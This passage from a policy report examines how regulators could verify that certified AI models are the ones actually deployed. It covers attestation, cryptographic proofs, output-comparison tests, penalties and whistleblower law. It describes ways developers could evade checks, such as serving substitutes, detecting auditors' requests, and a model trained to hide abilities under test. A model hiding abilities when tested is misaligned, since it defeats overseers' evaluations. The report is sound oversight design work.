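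Their prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on ordinary processors, producing 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed copy on a graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The procedure also lets a developer test a compressed model and release the full one, with proof that the first was made from the second. A certification regime shouldn't allow this, because the two can behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test and the full one 58.9 percent, though other differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

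Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from secure mode. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that secure mode on one Nvidia H100 reduced output by under 3 percent when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15 percent for a single request. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 percent on up to eight B200 chips, rising to 30 or 40 percent with badly configured software. They work for a secure-hardware company, and they did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single machine, so their figures don't cover models spread across several.

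Attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip maker and whoever houses the chip. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attacks, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that secure hardware is not secure by design against an attacker with physical access. An applicant that runs its own data centre has that access. The regulator could require the computers to be kept in someone else's building, or inspect the site.

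More basically, attestation covers only the requests that reach the enclave, so a company could keep a certified enclave for the regulator and send paying customers elsewhere. To prevent this, customers' software would have to reject any reply without a valid signature, and the signature would have to cover the whole system. Part of this exists already. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system instructions. But developers don't yet offer signed test results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that three had offered tools for reporting evaluations, none with cryptographic signatures on the results.

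### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on secure hardware, that a particular model produced a particular reply. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the model's weights that binds the company to those weights without revealing them. For each reply, it turns the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations, commits to all the intermediate numbers and answers random checks on them. If it used other weights or altered a step, the checks will almost certainly fail. Anyone can verify the proof without having the weights or repeating the computation.

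Until recently, such proofs took far too long to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. By November 2026, published systems took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). One of the fastest, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text and costs 6.4 cents.

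At that price, proving all 1,000 replies in the hacking-help test would cost about $64 and take one chip a little over a day, even if every exchange were 4,096 tokens long. Proving every reply to every customer would multiply the company's computing bill more than fortyfold, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a small random sample. If 1 percent of replies came from another model, asking for 300 proofs would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those replies (1 − 0.99^300), for about $19. The regulator should draw the sample from customers' records, because the company could leave the substituted replies out of its own records.

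The certified model might have to change to make this possible. Solberg's system avoids rounding differences between runs by producing proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the company would have to test and serve that version. Its most likely next token matched the original's 86 percent of the time on a standard text, though whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. The proofs also leak a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights.

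FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights hidden and works on a 400-billion-parameter model. Solberg, who has a competing design, says FlashProve normally checks only one token per proof and doesn't detect when a company cuts a reply short.

Even a perfect proof covers only the model's own arithmetic. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems don't check the rest of the process, so a provider could invent web search results and pass them to the genuine model. A missing filter would also go undetected.

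### Comparing the outputs

A regulator can also compare what the certified and released models write, which needs no cooperation from the company after approval. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to both models and collects about ten replies to each. It then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. From the average counts it calculates

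D = (similarity within the first model's replies) + (similarity within the second's) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

If the models are the same, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times, recalculating D each time.

In simulations with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected altered models 77 percent of the time (the median across several kinds of alteration). It detected a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits per weight, much less often. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that the output of 11 differed measurably from that of the weights Meta had published.

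A company can defeat this test by substituting only some of the replies. When Cai and colleagues took 20 percent of the replies from a compressed model, the detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for such mixtures. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising that model would find each token of a reply. The reply's score is

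z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider may use different randomness settings, which shift the scores of all replies together, so the auditor first adjusts for that shift. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold from honest configurations.

With 200 requests and 10 percent of replies substituted, the test caught at least 69 percent of cheats in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7 percent for each of the 26 honest services. It also usually flagged a service that ran the right model but added its own system instructions, which a regulator would want to know about.

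The test did worst in the case that matters most for certification, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. On the developer's own platform, with long replies, it never caught more than 7 percent of cheats, even with 400 requests and a quarter of replies substituted. A dishonest applicant would probably have a close variant of the certified model, such as one with less safety training. Mei and colleagues, of TokenRhythm Technologies, tested only models with public weights. For a closed model, the regulator would need the reserve copy.

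The company might also recognise the auditor's requests and send only those to the certified model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory emissions tests. The regulator should therefore buy access under ordinary customers' names and send ordinary-looking requests. It should keep doing this, because one pass is weak evidence of which model the company will serve next month. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about unofficial resellers of well-known models, where 11 of 24 services failed an identity check. Some resold models also scored as nearly twice as harmful as the official ones.

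A difference in output justifies inspecting the servers but doesn't prove substitution. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services with deliberate randomness turned off, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. None of these methods would help if a company trained the certified model to hide abilities under test, because the tested and released models would be identical.

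### Updates and retesting

Companies also change released models for good reasons, such as fixing a fault or blocking a new jailbreak. Requiring full certification for every change would make them put off repairs, but never requiring it could leave a certificate describing a model that was replaced within weeks.

*Certified Safe* proposes that each approval come with a deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card would set the legal conditions of release, and the instructions would list the safety and security measures the company must maintain afterwards. The card could also include the signed list of hashes, and the instructions could specify which changes require new tests.

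Any further training, however brief, should count as a major change, because research cited by Ansari shows that further training can disable a model's safeguards. New tools, a much longer reasoning time and routing to an untested model should count too, because each can give the model abilities that the original experiments didn't measure. After a major change, the applicant should repeat every experiment whose result could plausibly be affected. Compressing the weights or rewording the system instructions might need only the safeguard tests and a comparison of outputs. Moving the same files to another data centre would need only a notice to the regulator.

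Urgent repairs need an exception. The FDA lets drug companies strengthen a warning label first and seek approval afterwards, and an AI company could similarly tighten a filter immediately and submit the tests within a few weeks. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA also accepts a change plan with the original application. The manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test each one, and it can then make them without applying again. Such a plan would suit AI developers, who know they will update their models but not exactly when.

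Small changes can add up. If each update raises the rate of helpful replies to hacking requests by 0.05 percentage points, no single retest is likely to detect the increase, but ten updates will take a model from 0.7 to 1.2 percent. The applicant should therefore compare each new version with the reserve copy of the certified model, not with the previous version. The applicant will also be tempted to describe major changes as minor. A hash shows that the model has changed but not how much, so the regulator should pick some of the supposedly minor updates at random and test them in full.

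## Penalties, informants and legal powers

If being refused certification were the only consequence of submitting a falsified result, the developer of an unsafe model would lose little by trying. A regulator therefore needs penalties as well as checks, and how large the penalties must be depends on how often the checks catch falsified results.

### When fraud stops paying

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Suppose early approval is worth G to an applicant, and its detection probability is p. If the applicant escapes detection, it keeps G. If the regulator catches it, it loses G and pays a penalty, F. The expected gain from fraud is

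(1 − p)G − pF

Fraud is unprofitable when this is negative, which means that

F > G(1 − p) / p

In this example, G is $100 million. If the applicant falsifies five of its 100 experiments and the regulator repeats 20, the chance of drawing at least one false result is 68 percent, and F must exceed about $47 million. If the applicant falsifies only one, the chance of drawing it is 20 percent, and F must exceed $400 million. If the regulator exposes only half of the false results it draws, p for a single false result falls to 10 percent, and F must exceed $900 million.

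Rearranging the condition gives the detection probability that a particular penalty needs:

p > G / (G + F)

A fine of $1 million would deter a $100 million fraud only if the regulator caught more than 99 percent of such frauds.

The fine has to be larger if the regulator discovers the fraud after release, because by then the company has earned something from it. If the company keeps K of those earnings, F must exceed G(1 − p)/p + K. If the regulator can prove only half the frauds it detects, the fine also has to double, from $400 million to $800 million at a detection probability of 20 percent.

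The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of capture deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. A large chance of a modest fine therefore seems to deter people more than a small chance of a huge one, even when the expected fine is the same. The evidence is about individuals rather than companies, but it is still relevant because individuals run the tests.

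### Future approvals, staff and races

An applicant that expects to apply again has more to lose than the fine. If it would lose future approvals worth V by getting caught, fraud is unprofitable when F + V exceeds G(1 − p)/p. The loss of five later approvals worth $100 million each, or $500 million in total, is enough to deter a company at a detection probability of 20 percent, even without a fine. Repeated fraud also raises the chance of being caught at least once. A company that falsifies one result in each of five applications has only about a 33 percent chance of escaping detection every time (0.8^5).

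This protection disappears when a company doubts it will survive. A developer that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds has few later approvals to lose, and it can't pay a fine larger than its assets.

The calculation also changes when the people who cheat would not pay the penalty themselves, as at Daihatsu. Suppose a tester would lose a $50,000 bonus by reporting a failure. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the tester must expect to lose more than $200,000 on discovery to be deterred. A fine on the company affects the tester only if managers respond by checking the work or punishing whoever falsified it.

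Penalties for individuals are more direct. In 2017, American courts sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that executives of AI companies sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would put pressure on the people who set the deadlines. But an executive who knows nothing about a fraud can honestly sign, so the certificate should also state what the executive did to check. The regulator should treat prompt corrections leniently, or staff who discover an honest mistake will have a reason to hide it.

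A race between companies can make G, the gain from cheating, very large. If being first is worth $10 billion, the fine F must exceed $40 billion to deter cheating when the probability of detection is 20 percent, $4.7 billion when it is 68 percent, and about $530 million when it is 95 percent. Few companies could pay $40 billion, and a court would hesitate to order it, so improving detection is more practical than raising the fine. Delay also makes fines less of a deterrent, since a company that expects to dominate the market within two years may not worry much about a fine it would pay in eight.

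### What Volkswagen and Boeing paid

Volkswagen's penalties were among the largest ever for falsifying a product's approval. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, together about $7,300 for each car with the illegal software. A 2016 settlement had already committed it to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. At a detection probability of 20 percent, the total of about $19 billion would deter a fraud worth up to $4.75 billion, while the criminal fine and civil penalties alone would deter one worth up to about $1.1 billion.

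Boeing paid much less for deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX. Its 2021 settlement came to $2.5 billion, but the criminal fine was only $243.6 million. Prosecutors set the fine equal to Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. When the fine (F) equals the gain (G), fraud is unprofitable only if the probability of detection is above 50 percent.

The rest of the settlement was compensation, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. Boeing owed it because two planes had crashed. A company that falsified a test without causing a disaster might pay little more than the fine, so regulators can't rely on compensation to deter fraud before anyone gets hurt. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement. In 2025 they agreed to drop the charge, and Boeing committed a further $1.1 billion, including a second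 fine of $243.6 million.

### Suspending review of an applicant's other products

The FDA can suspend its review of a drug company's applications, which costs the company more than most fines. Under its Application Integrity Policy, adopted in 1991 after the generic-drug scandal, the FDA does this when it finds a pattern of false statements or similar misconduct that casts serious doubt on an applicant's data. It stops the scientific review of the applicant's pending applications until it has assessed whether the data are valid. To end the suspension, the company must cooperate with investigators, identify everyone involved in the misconduct, remove them from positions of authority over the data, and have outside consultants review its work. It may also have to withdraw applications and start again. A 1992 law added debarment, which bans companies or people convicted of certain drug-application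 crimes from the approval process.

Suspension has an advantage over a fixed fine when a race makes early release very valuable. Suppose fraud would bring a model's release forward by t months, each month on the market is worth v, and a caught applicant loses those t months and then waits another s months. Now G is tv and F is sv, and v cancels out:

s > t(1 − p) / p

To deter a fraud that gains a company three months, a suspension must last more than 12 months if the chance of detection is 20 percent, or about six weeks if it is 68 percent. These figures hold whatever a month is worth, as long as every month is worth the same. If the first company to release takes most of the market, the early months are worth more, and the suspension has to be longer.

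The regulator also has to be willing to use the power. In February 2009 the FDA applied the policy to Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in India, but in November 2011 it approved the generic version of Lipitor that the company made at a plant in New Jersey. Lipitor was then the best-selling drug in history, and patients and insurers wanted the cheaper version. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from customers, and perhaps from the military, if it suspended one of the few leading developers. It could make the threat more believable by fixing the length of suspensions in advance. The regulator should exempt urgent safety fixes to models already on sale.

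### What informants can reveal

Employees can report facts that checking a sample of experiments will not reveal. They may know that the applicant used similar requests to prepare its model for the test of whether it helps with hacking, that it deliberately chose weak jailbreaks, or that it plans to switch models after approval. They also know why somebody made a choice, which often distinguishes fraud from optimistic judgement.

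A whistleblower's report led to Daihatsu's first admission in April 2023. Volkswagen's supervisors had told staff not to disclose the defeat device, but an employee explained it to California's regulator in August 2015. At Ranbaxy, Dinesh Thakur led an internal review of the company's applications and found invented data. He reported this to the FDA in 2005 and later received more than $48 million from Ranbaxy's $500 million settlement.

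Employees often expose corporate fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent. In health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in industries where such claims are rare. Other differences between the industries may explain part of that gap, but it suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

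Informants can therefore reduce the penalty needed to deter fraud. Suppose ten employees know about a single false result and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If the regulator also has a 20 percent chance of drawing the experiment for checking, informants raise the probability of detection from 20 percent to about 52 percent, and the penalty needed to deter a $100 million fraud falls from $400 million to about $92 million. But colleagues' decisions are not really independent. If a company dismisses one informant and gets away with it, the other nine will probably keep quiet.

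Dyck and colleagues found that in 82 percent of cases where employees came forward under their own names, the employee lost the job, left under pressure or had to accept substantially different duties. Whistleblower protection usually means a ban on retaliation, a right to sue and a confidential way to report. These measures make up for part of the harm but give nobody a positive reason to speak.

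The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same formula would offer little incentive under an AI law with small fines. Thirty percent of $1 million is $300,000, which may be far less than a senior AI researcher would give up in unvested shares. A regulator could set a minimum reward and fund it with a levy on the industry. Rewards also attract weak or malicious claims, so an accusation should trigger an inspection of the records, not a penalty.

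California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the informant each month what they have done about the report. The law offers no reward. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law, though a June 2026 draft included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

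### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. On 9 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

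Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes OpenAI's full statement. OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that the firings were "about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It gave no details of the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

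Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak said the reason for the firing, given verbally and without details or anything in writing, was "the way I communicated with METR". Korbak suspected another reason: months of warnings inside the company that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni thought OpenAI's explanation implied a leak of intellectual property and denied leaking any. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

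In both accounts, contact with an outside organisation was part of the dispute. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. OpenAI maintains that the misconduct went further. The public evidence isn't enough to settle who is right, and none of the researchers has accused OpenAI of falsifying a test.

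SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Korbak's internal warnings could qualify if they met the law's standard for danger, but private evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so conversations with them might not be protected. A certification law could close this gap by protecting disclosures to official evaluators. It could also specify in advance what staff may show them, because employees who have to guess whether answering a question breaches company policy will tend to say less.

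### The laws and bills

The EU AI Act is the strongest law in force for checking a developer's results. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model and its source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

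The American state laws mainly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks (published plans for managing risk), and the state laws fit it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

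The only federal measure so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise signed on 29 September 2026 by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and give a board committee oversight of all this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

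In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai's company sells AI assurance services and would benefit from accreditation rules.

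Three federal proposals would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills rely on private independent verification organisations.

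A dash in the table means that the law gives no specific power of this kind or, for the three bills, that Hashim and colleagues describe none.

| Law or proposal | Inspect | Observe | Repeat tests | Run secret tests | Punish false statements | Block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Documents, model and source code | – | Yes, in its own evaluations | Possible in its own evaluations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No prior approval, but can restrict or recall |
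| California SB 53 (in force) | – | – | – | – | Up to $1 million per violation | – |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | – | – | – | – | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | – |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | By an auditor the company hires | – | – | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government evaluators inside companies | Government evaluators | – | Civil penalties for violations | Yes |
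| MONITOR Act (bill) | Private verifiers | – | Private verifiers | – | – | Yes, through prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Private verifiers | – | Private verifiers | – | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | Yes |

Under the deterrence condition, California's maximum fine for one violation deters a $100 million fraud only if the probability of detection exceeds 99 percent. A company with $30 billion in worldwide turnover could face a European fine of $900 million, which deters the same fraud if the probability exceeds 10 percent. The European fines also apply to misleading information that a company supplies through negligence, so the Commission doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie.

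A daily fine grows for as long as a false statement stands. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If a court treated a false statement as one continuing violation for 180 days, the fine could reach $180 million, which would deter the same fraud if the chance of detection were above 36 percent. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it covers only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it would do little about falsified experiments.

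Existing criminal law may matter more than some of these fines. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law would probably cover a false test result that a company gave the Commerce Department voluntarily. It wouldn't cover a lie to a private auditor unless the lie was meant to reach the government, so a law that relies on private verifiers should make lying to them an offence too.

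The timing of the SAFE AI Act is a serious weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the Act as a floor that states could build on.

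### Who should run the tests

If the applicant keeps running its own experiments under supervision, the regulator gets results from the people who know the model best, at the lowest cost. Supervision makes it much harder to invent results, describe the method falsely or leave out official runs. It does less to prevent private rehearsals, training on the test questions or weak elicitation. This arrangement also has the worst conflict of interest, because the people running the test work for the company that needs to pass it.

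If licensed private verifiers ran the official test, an applicant could no longer invent replies, alter marks or discard a bad official run without the verifier's help. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition should encourage verifiers to develop better methods, but it can also reward leniency if applicants choose whom to hire. The Gujarat experiment supports assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

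Anthropic's draft bill is weaker. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the client. There are only about five leading developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client could lose a fifth of its possible market. The draft would at least require evaluators to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

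Government evaluators would remove the same kinds of fraud without depending on the applicant's fees. They could also use classified knowledge of attacks and keep their test items away from private firms. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill for mandatory National Security Agency reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five companies to test, a government service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But the Institute warns that any requirement would be only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows.

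That agency would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British counterpart, AISI, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

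Government testers also have conflicts of interest. They may favour a company that supplies the military, or go easy on domestic developers for fear of falling behind China. Politicians can also interfere. The White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer reports that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was thought to be part of the reason. An independent agency whose director served a fixed term would be harder to pressure. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration has also considered a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. That would make the testers somewhat more independent of the White House but less independent of the companies.

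Changing who runs the test doesn't prevent model substitution or training on leaked questions, so any tester would still need reserve copies and fresh test items. The tester could also choose weak jailbreaks itself, through ignorance or a wish to please.

The best arrangement is probably for applicants to run the many routine experiments under supervision and for government evaluators to run the few dangerous-capability and safeguard tests that could block approval. The regulator could assign private verifiers to supply staff and specialist skills.

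Gottheimer's bill gives government reviewers 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and allows a model's release if they don't finish in time. An applicant could therefore benefit from sending incomplete files or software that doesn't run, without falsifying anything. The review period should start only when the regulator has a working copy of the model and everything it needs to repeat the tests.
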